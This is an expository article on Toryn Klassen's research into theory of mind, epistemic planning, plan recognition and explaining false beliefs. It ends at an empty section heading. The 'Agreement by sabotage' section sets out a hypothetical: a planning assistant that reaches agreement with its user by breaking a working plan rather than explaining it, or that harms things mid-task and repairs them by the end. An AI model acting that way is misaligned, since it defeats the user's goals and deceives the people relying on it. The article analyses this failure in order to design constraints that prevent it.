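# Toryn Klassen's work on theory of mind, epistemic plan recognition and explanation

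## Klassen's research and the basics of reasoning about beliefs

Toryn Klassen is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who studies how an artificial agent can represent its own beliefs and those of others. He took his master's degree (2015) and doctorate (2021) there under Sheila McIlraith and Hector Levesque, then stayed as a postdoctoral fellow with McIlraith. His home page still lists that position, and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, lists him as a CIFAR AI Safety Postdoctoral Fellow. Both profiles are undated and the newest paper on his publication list is from 2024, so he may have changed jobs since. His safety research deals with fairness over time and with side effects, the unwanted changes an AI system can cause when its stated objective leaves things out. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $80,000 to the university for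 his work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

### Early work on belief

Klassen worked on belief well before working on safety. In the standard logic of belief, an agent who believes some sentences automatically believes everything that follows from them. Klassen's master's research was on ways around this problem, which is called logical omniscience. *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) splits belief into levels, where level k covers whatever the agent can work out with k units of effort, measured by the depth of reasoning by cases. Suppose an agent believes at level 0 that the match is off if it rains, and that the match is off if it does not rain. The agent may not believe at level 0 that the match is off, but it does at level 1, because splitting once into the cases of rain and no rain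 is enough to reach that conclusion.

The logic could represent only one agent. The three ended with a problem they could not yet handle, which was to formalise how an instructor might help her students by telling them that she expects the exam to be easy. A logically omniscient student would gain little from the remark, since she would already have every answer that her beliefs imply.

In *Towards Representing What Readers of Fiction Believe* (2017), Klassen, Levesque and McIlraith described a reader whose beliefs change with each sentence, and who also has beliefs about what she will believe later. Their genre-savvy reader of mysteries expects the first character a naive reader would think guilty to be innocent. She is reasoning about another mind, but only in a limited sense, because her knowledge base has to contain a complete specification of the naive reader's. For that reason, Klassen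 and colleagues did not count the logic as truly multi-agent.

Klassen's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Representing Plausible Beliefs about States, Actions, and Processes*, is about beliefs that an agent can give up. Klassen describes it as building on two conference papers. The earlier one, *Specifying Plausibility Levels for Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus* by Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2018), ranks the situations an agent considers possible by counting the abnormalities in each. The agent believes whatever holds in the situations with the fewest abnormalities. If an observation rules those situations out, the agent moves to the ones with the next fewest and drops some of its old beliefs. In the sequel, *Changing Beliefs about Domain Dynamics in the Situation Calculus* (2020), an agent fails to pick up certain objects and comes to assume, without being told, that they were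 slippery.

### Theory of mind and the belief operator

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to oneself and others. Klassen's later work with McIlraith and Maayan Shvo, also at Toronto, gives artificial agents a version of this ability by writing the beliefs down in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief. *Epistemic Plan Recognition* (Shvo, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) adds a belief operator for each agent to propositional logic, so that B_i φ means "agent i believes φ".

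Say that Ann and Ben both saw a key in a drawer. Ben goes out, and Ann moves the key to a shelf. Now four things are true:

- shelf
- B_Ann shelf
- B_Ben drawer
- B_Ann B_Ben drawer

The last line is a nested belief, a belief about another agent's belief. Its depth, the number of stacked belief operators, is two.

What makes such formulas true or false is a set of possible worlds, together with a record of which worlds each agent considers possible from where. Two worlds are enough for the key:

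| World | Where the key is | Worlds Ann considers possible | Worlds Ben considers possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w1 (the actual one) | shelf | w1 | w2 |
| w2 | drawer | w2 | w2 |

An agent believes a sentence if it is true in every world that the agent considers possible. At w1 Ben considers only w2 possible, and the key is in the drawer there, so B_Ben drawer holds. Checking a nested belief takes one step per operator. To check B_Ann B_Ben drawer at w1, we move to Ann's only world (w1 again), then from there to Ben's only world (w2), and check whether the key is in the drawer. The bottom row makes B_Ben B_Ann drawer true, so Ben is wrong about Ann as well as the key.

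If Ben had come home and heard that someone might have moved the key, his column would include both worlds. He would then believe that the key is in the drawer or on the shelf, without believing either one in particular.

The record of who considers what possible has to obey some rules, and the rules fix how belief behaves. Shvo and colleagues use a standard set called KD45, which comes to this in words:

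- *Closure under known implications* (K): an agent who believes φ, and believes that φ implies ψ, believes ψ.
- *Consistency* (D): an agent who believes φ does not also believe its negation.
- *Awareness of what one believes* (4): an agent who believes φ believes that it does.
- *Awareness of what one does not believe* (5): an agent who does not believe φ believes that it does not.

The group models belief rather than knowledge because nothing on the list requires a belief to be true. A logic of knowledge adds the rule that an agent always considers the actual world possible, so whatever it knows is true. Ben's row for w1 breaks that rule. A logic of knowledge alone could not represent his mistake, and mistakes are most of what the group wants to reason about. Knowledge can still be defined in terms of belief, and Shvo and McIlraith (2019), in *Towards Empathetic Planning*, define it as true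 belief. This definition is rough, since it counts a lucky guess as knowledge, but it keeps the formalism simple.

KD45 is also a strong idealisation of people. Closure brings back the logical omniscience that Klassen's 2015 paper was meant to avoid. In this logic, someone who believes the rules of chess also believes the correct verdict on every position. The idealisation extends to nested beliefs, since Ann must take Ben to be as perfect a reasoner as she is. She can represent Ben as misinformed about the key, but not as having all the relevant facts and failing to put them together, which is a common way for people to go wrong.

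### Planning when goals concern beliefs

Automated planning is the search for a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal. In classical planning, a state is a list of facts, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can be performed, and effects, which make facts true or false. For example, moving the key from the drawer to the shelf has the precondition that the key is in the drawer and the effect that it is on the shelf instead.

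In epistemic planning, goals and effects can also concern beliefs. Ann might want the key to be on the shelf while Ben still believes it is in the drawer, written shelf ∧ B_Ben drawer. The second half is an epistemic goal, a goal about what someone knows or believes. Ann can achieve both halves by waiting until Ben leaves and then moving the key. If she moved it while he watched, she would achieve only the first.

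The extra power makes planning harder to compute. A classical problem has finitely many facts and therefore finitely many states, so a computer can in principle try them all. In the general form of epistemic planning, a state is a whole model of possible worlds, and an action can be a bundle of events that some agents cannot tell apart. Performing the action pairs each world with each event that could have happened there, so the model can grow at every step, and there is no maximum size at which the search could stop. Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, reports that with only two agents, whether a plan exists is already undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly for every problem. This holds even when the actions change only beliefs.

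Until recently, no one knew whether the plan existence problem was decidable when actions have no physical effects and their preconditions contain no nested beliefs. Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, proved that this case is undecidable too. The proof translates Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle that no program can solve in general, into planning. Given a set of tiles, each with one string of 0s and 1s on top and another below, the puzzle asks whether some row of tiles (repeats allowed) reads the same along the top as along the bottom. The first actions of a plan lay tiles by lengthening two chains of possible worlds, and the later actions strip matching symbols off the ends. A plan exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a program that could decide every planning problem could also decide every puzzle, which is impossible. Achilleos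 also notes that the problem is decidable for a single agent who is aware of what it does not believe, as KD45 requires, so with agents of this kind it becomes undecidable only when there is more than one.

Planners therefore have to accept restrictions. If preconditions mention only physical facts, the problem is decidable, although the known bound on the running time gains another exponential with each level of belief in the goal. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (2023) changes the logic instead of the actions. It adds an axiom about swapping the order of two agents' knowledge, which keeps the models to a bounded size. That result is for a logic of knowledge, so it doesn't cover Ben's false belief.

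### RP-MEP: nested beliefs as ordinary facts

*Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (Muise, Belle, McIlraith and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2022) presents RP-MEP ("restricted perspectival multi-agent epistemic planning"), a planner that limits expressiveness but can still represent false beliefs. RP-MEP translates an epistemic problem into a classical one and passes the result to an existing classical planner.

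All planning happens from one agent's point of view, say Ann's, and a state lists what Ann believes. Each nested belief becomes a single true-or-false fact. Because the list is Ann's, the fact "Ben believes drawer" stands for B_Ann B_Ben drawer. To a classical planner, this fact has no inner structure and no connection with "Ben believes not-drawer", so the translation has to supply the logic by adding effects to the actions. For example, an action that makes "Ben believes shelf" true also makes "Ben believes not-shelf" false, which keeps Ben's beliefs consistent.

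Other extra effects track who notices what. The modeller gives each action a condition for awareness, such as being in the room, and the translation updates the beliefs of the agents who meet it. Ben is out when Ann moves the key, so "Ben believes drawer" stays on the list, although his belief is now false. Lying is just as easy to model. A truthful announcement that the door is open has the precondition that it is open, and deleting that precondition allows the announcement to be a lie.

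Muise and colleagues accept two restrictions in return. First, the planner excludes either-or beliefs. It can store that Ben considers the shelf possible and the drawer possible, but not that he believes the key is in one of the two. Second, Ann's list cannot include the fact that Ben has a belief about where the key is without specifying that belief, although thoughts of this kind ("ask Ben, he'll know") are an ordinary part of theory of mind. A modeller can sometimes encode such cases by hand.

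The other restriction is a fixed limit on depth, without which the list of facts would never end. Even with the limit it grows quickly. Each new layer names one of n agents and says either "believes" or "considers possible", which makes 2n ways to extend every existing formula. One physical fact and its negation therefore give 2 × (2n)^k formulas at depth k. Muise and colleagues tested the planner on a problem called Corridor, where agents walk between rooms and announce a secret, truthfully or not, to whoever is in earshot. The translation produced this many facts:

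| Agents | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 54 | 558 | 18,702 |
| 5 | 62 | 2,262 | 222,262 |
| 7 | 70 | 5,950 | out of memory |

The formula plus a constant 40, for facts that do not depend on depth, matches every number in the table. For three agents at depth three, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 6 + 36 + 216) = 518, and adding 40 makes 558. Translation and search together took 0.13 seconds for three agents at depth one and 59 seconds at depth five. With five agents at depth five, translation alone took almost half an hour, and the planner then ran out of memory.

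How much this matters depends on how deeply people need to reason about each other. Muise and colleagues found that most of their interesting cases needed depth one or two, not counting the planning agent's own layer, and the story of the key needs only one. At such depths, the translation can make planning much faster. On a gossip problem with four agents, depth one and a goal of four conditions, RP-MEP took 0.47 seconds, while EFP2.0, a planner that works directly on possible-worlds models, took 2,698. However, EFP2.0 handles either-or beliefs, greater depth barely slows it, and on one depth-two problem it was about ten times faster than RP-MEP once the irrelevant facts had been removed by hand.

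Four papers by Klassen and his co-authors put beliefs of this kind to work:

- 2020: *Epistemic Plan Recognition*, by Shvo, Klassen, Shirin Sohrabi and McIlraith, on inferring a person's plan and goal from observed behaviour, taking into account what that person believes.
- 2020: *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, by Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, on explanations that fit the beliefs of whoever receives them.
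- 2022: *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, by Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, on mistaken beliefs about whether a plan will work.
- 2023: *Epistemic Side Effects: An AI Safety Problem*, by Klassen, Parand Alamdari and McIlraith, on AI systems that change what people know or believe while pursuing some other objective.

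## Epistemic plan recognition: inferring a goal from what the actor believes

In plan recognition, an observer sees some of an agent's actions and tries to work out its goal and the rest of its plan. This is the reverse of planning, which starts from a goal and looks for actions that achieve it. Researchers call the observed agent the actor.

Early systems mostly matched behaviour against a library of known plans. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the library with a planner, so the observer needs only a description of the available actions and a list of possible goals. In their method, a goal explains the observed actions if at least one optimal plan for it contains them, so a single wasted step can rule out every goal on the list. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), they ranked the goals by probability instead.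 Both versions assume that the actor and the observer have complete information about the starting situation, so the actor cannot be mistaken about it.

### Plans that rest on a mistake

People are often mistaken, and Pollack (1986), in *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers*, had already worked out what this means for plan recognition. She studied question-answering programs, which must guess the plan behind a question to answer it well. Existing programs had a single set of rules about what each action requires and treated those rules as the beliefs of both the user and the program.

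In Pollack's example, a caller plans to find out how a friend is feeling by phoning the hospital and asking for her room. If the friend has already gone home, the call won't work. The caller still has a plan, because having one depends on what the caller believes and intends, even if the caller is wrong about what the actions will achieve.

Pollack also wrote a small demonstration program, SPIRIT, that answered questions about computer mail. Suppose a user wants to stop Tom, the system manager, from reading a file, and asks how to make it readable by faculty only. A good answer gives the command but warns that file permissions don't apply to the system manager. To give this warning, the program has to attribute to the user a belief that the program treats as false.

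Pollack called a plan like this ill-formed, meaning that it won't work but the observer can see why the actor thinks it will. She contrasted it with what she called an incoherent question, such as when someone wants to talk to a friend and therefore asks how to stand on his head. The observer knows what he intends to do but cannot find any belief that would explain why he expects it to help.

### The cake example

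Shvo and colleagues brought Pollack's distinction into plan recognition with planners. They made two additions to the problem. The actor's goal may be epistemic, and the observer's own beliefs, including its beliefs about the actor's beliefs, are part of the input. In full, the input consists of:

- the observer's initial beliefs;
- action descriptions, with a separate one for each agent, so that the observer can believe that the actor misunderstands what an action does;
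- a set of candidate goals;
- a sequence of observations, each of which is an action, some facts that the observer sees right after it, or both.

The output is a plan and a goal. To fit the observations, the plan must contain the observed actions in the right order, perhaps with others in between, and the observed facts must hold at the right points. The definition does not require the plan to achieve the goal; whether it does, and according to whose beliefs, is a separate question.

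In the group's running example, Alice takes a bus from her home to a shop, buys a cake and sets off for her friend Eve's party with a bag. The candidate goals include having the cake at home, having it at work and having it at the party. The observer infers that she wants it at the party, and her plan works according to both her beliefs and the observer's.

Now suppose Alice has the wrong address and the observer knows this. Alice believes her plan will get her to the party, but the observer believes it will take her somewhere else. The plan is ill-formed, which the group defines as achieving the goal according to the actor's beliefs but not the observer's.

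If Alice instead buys the cake and throws it away, the plan fails according to both sets of beliefs, and the group calls it incoherent. This label is relative to a goal, so throwing the cake away might still make sense for some purpose other than getting it to the party.

In the last version, Alice wants to surprise Eve. Her goal is at(Cake, Party) ∧ ¬B_Eve at(Cake, Party), meaning that the cake is at the party and Eve does not believe that it is. The observer sees Alice hide the cake in a dark bag. Alice believes that Eve is at the party and that everyone there will see her and the bag but not what is inside. She therefore believes that Eve will still not believe there is a cake. To recognise this goal, the observer has to track what Alice believes about Eve's beliefs, because the cake's location alone would not explain the bag.

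A helpful observer should react differently to the two kinds of failure. If the plan is ill-formed, the observer should help the actor, for example by giving Alice the right address as soon as she heads for the wrong one. If the plan is incoherent, the observer should learn more about the actor, for example by asking Alice what she is doing, because the observer may be the one who is mistaken. If it wrongly believes that Alice knows the right address, her trip to the wrong one will look incoherent, even though she just has a false belief about the address.

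### Adequate beliefs

Shvo and colleagues call the observer's beliefs about the actor adequate if, for every candidate goal and every plan that fits the observations, the beliefs the observer attributes to the actor and the actor's real beliefs agree on whether the plan achieves the goal. The observer can be wrong about anything else in the actor's mind.

The group proves that if a plan achieves one of the candidate goals according to the actor's real beliefs, an observer with adequate beliefs never finds it incoherent. Adequacy means that the plan also achieves that goal according to the beliefs the observer attributes to the actor, whereas an incoherent plan fails according to those beliefs.

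This nearly restates the definition, but its contrapositive is useful. If the actor's plan makes no sense for any candidate goal, then the observer is wrong about her beliefs, her goal is missing from the list, or she isn't following a plan that would work according to her own beliefs. The observer can't find out which by checking adequacy directly, because that would require knowing what the actor really believes.

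### The algorithm

The algorithm turns the recognition problem into an epistemic planning problem, so that an existing epistemic planner can do the search. It adapts the method of Ramírez and Geffner.

The algorithm first forces plans to fit the observations. For each observation, it adds bookkeeping facts, which record whether the plan has accounted for that observation, and "explain" actions, which make those facts true. For example, suppose the observation is that Alice bought a cake and then had one. Including the purchase in the plan sets a flag. One explain action requires this flag and requires that the plan has already explained the bus ride. Another requires that Alice now has the cake, and marks the whole observation as explained. Explain actions don't change the world or anyone's beliefs, so deleting them at the end leaves an ordinary plan that fits the observations in order.

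The planner then runs twice for each candidate goal, once to find a plan that fits the observations and once to find one that doesn't. In both runs, the plan must end with the actor *believing* the goal holds, whether or not it really does. This allows ill-formed plans, so Alice's trip to the wrong address counts as a plan for reaching the party.

Let Δ be the cost of the plan that fits minus the cost of the plan that doesn't, where each action costs 1. The algorithm estimates the probability of the observations O given the goal G as

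P(O|G) ≈ e^(−βΔ) / (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where β is a positive constant that determines how strongly a detour counts against a goal. Bayes' rule, with equal prior probabilities, converts these values into a probability for each goal. The algorithm returns the most likely goal, choosing at random if there is a tie, along with the plan that fits the observations.

In an invented example, β = 1 and the actor is going to either a café or a library. She turns left. One of the shortest routes to the café starts with a left turn and another doesn't, so Δ = 0 and the formula gives 0.5. Turning left makes the trip to the library two steps longer, so Δ = 2 and the formula gives about 0.12. Dividing each value by their sum gives probabilities of about 81% for the café and 19% for the library.

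The formula considers only the best plan that includes the observed action and the best plan that doesn't, ignoring how many there are of each. Ramírez and Geffner point out that if a goal has four equally good plans and only one includes the action, the formula gives the action a probability of one half, although counting the plans would give one quarter. They consider the approximation reasonable when better plans are much more likely than worse ones and the best plans don't tie.

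### Tests on spreading secrets

Shvo and colleagues tested the algorithm in two domains. In Grapevine, an agent moves between the rooms of a villa and shares secrets with whoever is in the room. In Selective Communication, the rooms lie along a corridor and people in neighbouring rooms can also hear. The goals were epistemic, such as everyone learning a piece of information, or one guest having a false belief about what another guest believes. Each problem had seven candidate goals, and there were ten problems per setting. The observer saw 10, 40, 70 or 100% of the actions in an optimal plan for the true goal.

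The group used three planners that find optimal plans: RP-MEP, MEPK and EFP, the predecessor of EFP2.0. It also ran RP-MEP in a faster configuration that accepts longer plans. With 40% or more of the actions observed, the true goal was among the most likely in every problem that the optimal planners solved. With 10% observed, the results were as follows (times are averages in seconds, and "success" means that the true goal was among the most likely):

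| Setting | Belief depth | Success, optimal planners | RP-MEP time | MEPK time | EFP time | Fast RP-MEP time | Fast RP-MEP success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grapevine, 2 guests, 3 rooms | 1 | 100% | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 37% |
| Grapevine, 2 guests, 3 rooms | 3 | 100% | 549 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 60 | 34% |
| Grapevine, 4 guests, 5 rooms | 1 | 89% | 576 | 26 | not run | 168 | 33% |
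| Grapevine, 4 guests, 5 rooms | 3 | 89% | 740 | 27 | not run | 250 | 32% |
| Selective Communication, 8 agents, 4 rooms | 1 | 85% | 67 | 0.4 | 325 | 5.4 | 33% |
| Selective Communication, 8 agents, 4 rooms | 3 | 85% | 913 | 9.5 | 325 | 256 | 35% |

Ten yes-or-no results cannot average to 85% or 89%, so the averaging must involve some step that the group does not describe.

Going from depth one to depth three made RP-MEP about 300 times slower in the smallest setting. Depth had no effect on EFP, so the slowdown comes from RP-MEP's translation into classical planning rather than from plan recognition itself. EFP did slow down in the smallest setting as the share of observed actions rose to 100%, from 1.5 to 58 seconds, and the group could not model the larger Grapevine problems for EFP. MEPK exceeded the 30-minute limit on those problems when it had to fit every action.

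The method depends heavily on good plans. In the smallest setting at depth one, the fast configuration halved the time but cut success from 100% to 37%. The algorithm uses the difference in length between two plans, and a few unnecessary steps in either plan can outweigh that difference.

The success rates for the optimal planners may overstate how well they identify the goal, because a tie for first place counts as a success. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's own tests, a word-spelling task with 20 candidate goals and 10% of actions observed, the true goal was always among the most likely, but on average so were five others. Shvo and colleagues don't report the size of ties, so it's unclear how often their algorithm picked out the true goal alone.

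The observations also suit the method unusually well, since they come from optimal plans and the algorithm assumes that actors avoid detours. Real actors vary more, even when they are efficient. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, tested a different recogniser on five plans for each goal. With 10% of the actions visible, 13% of the goals it selected were right when it had to succeed on all five plans, compared with 81% without that requirement. They tested only physical goals, but there is no obvious reason epistemic goals would be easier to recognise.

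### The rescue test

The secrets domains test whether the algorithm can recognise epistemic goals. A separate test covers the case where the observer is wrong about the actor's beliefs. In it, Eve, Alice and Bob are on a grid, and Eve needs help from either Alice or Bob. Alice has moved without Eve noticing, so Eve heads for where she wrongly believes Alice is. Bob, the observer, has to work out where Eve is going.

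The group ran 20 versions of this problem, varying the size of the grid and the positions, with two versions of Bob. One knows that Eve has a false belief about Alice's location. The other assumes that Eve knows where Alice really is. The table gives the share of problems in which Bob ranked Eve's true goal first:

| Bob's beliefs about Eve | 10% of actions observed | 30% of actions observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
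| Knows of her false belief | 90% | 100% |
| Assumes she knows where Alice is | 10% | 15% |

The gap is very large, but it can't be used to estimate how much theory of mind helps in general, because all 20 problems are variants of one story, and in each the uninformed Bob is wrong about the belief that matters most. Shvo and colleagues note that an observer with inadequate beliefs could do much better or much worse, depending on what it is wrong about. The candidate goals in the test were the cells of the grid, but Shvo and colleagues do not explain how Eve's belief about Alice affects the cost of walking to a cell.

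More importantly, the informed Bob did not have to discover Eve's false belief, although finding out what someone believes is often the hard part in practice. The general definition allows for a mistaken observer, but the algorithm assumes an omniscient one, who already knows everything relevant about the actor's mind.

Like RP-MEP, the algorithm excludes either-or beliefs, so it can't represent Eve setting out to check which of two cells Alice is in. It also recognizes a plan only after the fact, from a complete set of observations, but Alice needs the right address while she is still on her way. The group left recognizing plans in progress to future work.

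### Inferring the beliefs along with the goal

Newer methods try to infer the actor's beliefs and goal together. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) presents one such model, LaBToM. In its test setting, a player in a maze looks for keys in boxes to reach one of four gems. For each combination of a goal, an arrangement of the keys and an initial belief about that arrangement, LaBToM calculates how likely the player's moves would be. The calculation assumes that she prefers moves that seem to take little effort given her beliefs, and that she drops any possibility her observations contradict. Bayes' rule then gives probabilities for her goal and her beliefs at the same time. If she walks past two boxes to open a third, for example, the combinations in which she expects to find a key there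 become more likely.

LaBToM eases several of the limits above. It doesn't need to be given the player's beliefs, or even the contents of the boxes. It represents beliefs as probabilities, so a player can be unsure which of two boxes holds the key, and it updates its estimates as the player moves. To test it, Ying and colleagues had 186 people watch the player and rate statements about her beliefs. LaBToM's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with these ratings, compared with 0.10 for a version built on the assumption that the player's beliefs were true. These figures measure agreement with human observers, who can also be wrong about the player.

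Someone still has to describe the maze and its rules by hand. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, automated this step with a system called LIRAS. It uses a language model to turn plain-English instructions into action descriptions and a model of the actor, then infers beliefs and goals with Bayes' rule. In one task, a student walks around a campus and chooses a food truck for lunch. LIRAS's estimates of the student's beliefs had a correlation of 0.80 with people's judgements. The correlation was 0.03 when the same language model did the inference itself, using the descriptions it had written. OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model at the time, reached 0.52 without the Bayesian part. LIRAS has so far worked only in grid worlds whose rules the instructions spell out.

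In both systems, the actor has beliefs about the maze or the campus but not about other people's beliefs, so neither system could infer why Alice hides the cake. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does allow nested beliefs of any depth. It relies on a language model to propose hypotheses about each mental state and to estimate the probabilities that connect them, so the accuracy of its answers depends on those estimates.

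False beliefs may also be hard to infer from behaviour at all. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trained a neural network on simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places and wrongly believe that some of them are closed. Although the training data included the pedestrians' actual beliefs, the network scored only 33% at identifying the false ones, on a measure (F1) that penalises both misses and false alarms. Removing the belief component changed the accuracy of its destination predictions by less than one percentage point. The pedestrians were wrong about several places at once, including some they may never have intended to visit, whereas in the rescue test a single false belief determined where Eve went, and Bob either knew about it or didn't.

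## Explaining and correcting plans when people hold false beliefs

An observer that knows someone holds a false belief can try to correct it, but what it should say depends on what else that person believes. Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, illustrate this with three housemates. While Tom is away, Mary and Bob find a hole in the roof. That night it rains and the floor gets wet. Bob sleeps in a windowless room and doesn't notice the rain. Tom notices it when he comes home that night, but he doesn't know about the hole. In the morning, Mary explains the wet floor to Bob by telling him that it rained, and to Tom by telling him about the hole.

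All three believe that rain and a hole in the roof together make the floor wet, so each man needs only the part of the explanation he is missing. Mary can choose the right part for each man because she has beliefs about what Bob and Tom believe.

### What counts as an explanation

The group's definition relies on belief revision, the process by which an agent takes in new information and gives up old beliefs that conflict with it. A statement α explains β to an agent if, after revising its beliefs by α, the agent believes β and its beliefs are consistent. In symbols, this is

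[α]_i (B_i β ∧ ¬B_i ⊥),

where [α]_i means "after agent i revises its beliefs by α" and ⊥ is a contradiction.

Under an older definition in logic, a statement E explains an observation O, given a fixed set of sentences T, if T and E are consistent and together imply O. Both E and O must therefore be consistent with T. In the formal version of the story, Bob initially believes that it didn't rain and that the floor is dry. "It rained" contradicts the first belief, so it can't explain the wet floor to him under the older definition. No other statement could either, because anything that implied a wet floor would contradict his belief that the floor is dry. Under the new definition, Bob drops both beliefs, and "it rained" explains the wet floor.

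The new definition is permissive. If Bob believes what Mary tells him, "the floor is wet" counts as an explanation of the wet floor, because he believes it afterwards. The older definition has the same gap. The statement can also be false, as when Mary tells Bob that Tom poured water all over the floor and he didn't. Shvo and colleagues treat truthfulness as a separate criterion for preferring one explanation to another, along with minimality (saying no more than the listener needs) and plausibility. They count an explanation as truthful if the explainer believes it, even if it is false.

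Mary also needs adequate beliefs, which here means being right about which statements would explain the wet floor to Bob. The group gives three ways for her to go wrong:

| What Mary wrongly believes about Bob | What she tells him | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He doesn't know about the hole | It rained and there is a hole | He hears something he already knew |
| He knows about the rain but not the hole | There is a hole | He still has no reason to think the floor is wet |
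| He knows that the floor is wet | Nothing | He goes on believing that it is dry |

Sometimes an explainer wants one listener to understand and another not to. If Mary says "it rained" in front of Bob and Tom, only Bob can work out that the floor is wet. The group compares this to a parent explaining something to the other parent without their child understanding.

The 2020 paper has no implementation. The group deliberately left open what a belief state is and how revision works, so that their definition of an explanation could apply to a human brain or a neural network as well as to a list of formulas. As a result, the paper doesn't show how to find an explanation.

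### Working backwards through a plan

In *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind* (2022), Shvo and colleagues showed how to compute explanations of whether a plan will work. The key step is to turn "this plan will work" into an ordinary formula about the starting situation, which agents can then have beliefs about.

In their example, Bob is in a hallway and wants a medical kit. Alice, a robot or virtual assistant, believes that the kit is in room B. She also believes that Bob thinks it is in room A, so she expects him to walk to room A and pick it up there. To find out what this plan depends on, we start from the goal and work backwards:

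- For Bob to end up holding the kit, he and the kit must both be in room A just before he picks it up.
- Walking from the hallway puts Bob in room A, so before that step he only has to be in the hallway. Walking doesn't move the kit, so it must already be in room A.

The validity formula is therefore "the kit is in room A and Bob is in the hallway". The plan works if and only if this is true at the start. Alice believes it is false, and she believes Bob believes it is true.

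This is a discrepancy, a mismatch that Alice perceives between her own beliefs and Bob's. The formal definition also covers cases where Alice does not know what Bob thinks, because she perceives a discrepancy about a formula unless she believes that she and Bob agree that it is true or agree that it is false.

There is another discrepancy in the story. Mary knows that the kit is in room B, but she wrongly assumes that Bob knows this too. She would therefore expect him to go to room B. The group describes three repairs:

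- *Alice tells Bob that the kit is not in room A.* Both now believe that his plan will fail.
- *Alice carries the kit from room B to room A.* Both now believe that his plan will work. Bob never finds out that he was wrong.
- *Alice tells Mary that Bob believes the kit is in room A.* Mary can now predict where Bob will go. Bob still goes to the wrong room.

Telling Bob where the kit is not doesn't get him the kit, so the group runs the method again on the plan of going to room B. Bob wrongly thinks that plan would fail, and resolving this discrepancy means telling him where the kit is.

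The same method applies when Bob's goal is epistemic. In one test scenario, Bob plans to bring the kit to a drop zone and send Mary a message so that she knows it is there. He is right about the kit but doesn't know Mary's communication device is broken. Alice can warn him that Mary won't get the message. In another, Bob wants to tell one person a secret without a second person hearing it, but the door to the next room is open. Alice can tell him about the door or close it herself.

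### Agreement by sabotage

Giving a machine the goal of reaching agreement with its user is risky. Suppose a planning system has a good plan, but its user doubts that the plan will work. The system could explain why it will, or it could break the plan, and then both would agree that it won't work. Shvo and colleagues point out that breaking the plan satisfies their basic definition of a repair.

To rule it out, they add a constraint, a formula that must also be true when the repair is finished. Here the constraint would be that the system and the user both end up believing that the plan *works*, which the system can't achieve by breaking the plan.

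Constraints can also protect other people. If Mary were planning to collect the kit from room B, Alice would spoil that plan by carrying the kit to room A for Bob, and Mary wouldn't know. Requiring that Mary's plan still work would force Alice to choose another repair, such as talking to Bob.

*Explaining the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, a 2021 workshop paper by Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, used a stricter definition, under which Alice had to end up with the same opinion of the plan that she started with. This excluded sabotage, but it also excluded carrying the kit to room A, because that changes her opinion from "it will fail" to "it will work". The 2022 definition allows both, so someone has to write constraints that forbid only the harmful changes. These constraints apply only to the final situation, so Alice could still ruin something along the way and fix it before the end.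 The group mentions constraints on the whole course of a repair as a possible extension.

### The algorithm and its running time

The algorithm takes Bob's plan and goal as given. Plan recognition could supply them, but the group left combining the two to future work. It then has three steps:

1. RP-MEP translates the problem into classical planning.
2. The algorithm works backwards through Bob's plan to find the validity formula. It then lists the ways the formula could be true and the ways it could be false.
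3. A classical planner looks for the shortest sequence of actions after which Alice believes one item on the list and believes that Bob believes it too.

For the medical kit, the list has three items: the kit is in room A and Bob is in the hallway; the kit is not in room A; Bob is not in the hallway. Because of the last item, getting Bob out of the hallway would count as a repair under the basic goal, if Alice had some way of doing it. They would then agree that his plan, which starts in the hallway, can't work. The group proves that every plan the algorithm returns resolves the discrepancy. The published algorithm doesn't take constraints as input, so the researchers removed actions by hand to control the kind of repair in their tests.

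They ran it on nine planning domains, with ten problems per setting. These are average times in seconds for five of them:

| Domain | Depth 2 (2 agents) | Depth 3 (3 agents) | Depth 5 (5 agents) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search and rescue | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1,552 |
| Gripper | 1.3 | 4.5 | 573 |
| Depots | 21 | 37 | 4,028 |
| Logistics | 47 | 59 | out of memory |
| Zeno Travel | 22 | 51 | out of memory |

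Alice's own beliefs count as one layer, so the story of Bob's mistake has depth two and the story of Mary's has depth three. At depth five, Alice has to correct what Mary believes that Charlie believes that Rose believes that Bob believes. The number of agents rises with the depth, so the table can't separate their effects. The sharp increase at depth five may matter little in practice, since the group, like Muise and colleagues, found few interesting cases beyond depth three.

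The planner's solutions used communication in 74% of problems, but the researchers point out a bias towards it. The planner favours short plans, and they had usually modelled telling someone something as a single action, whereas moving an object takes several. The figure therefore isn't evidence that talking is generally the better repair.

Communication is also simpler in the model than in real life. Alice can only say what she believes, she assumes that others will believe her, and Bob never asks how she knows.

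### A test with people

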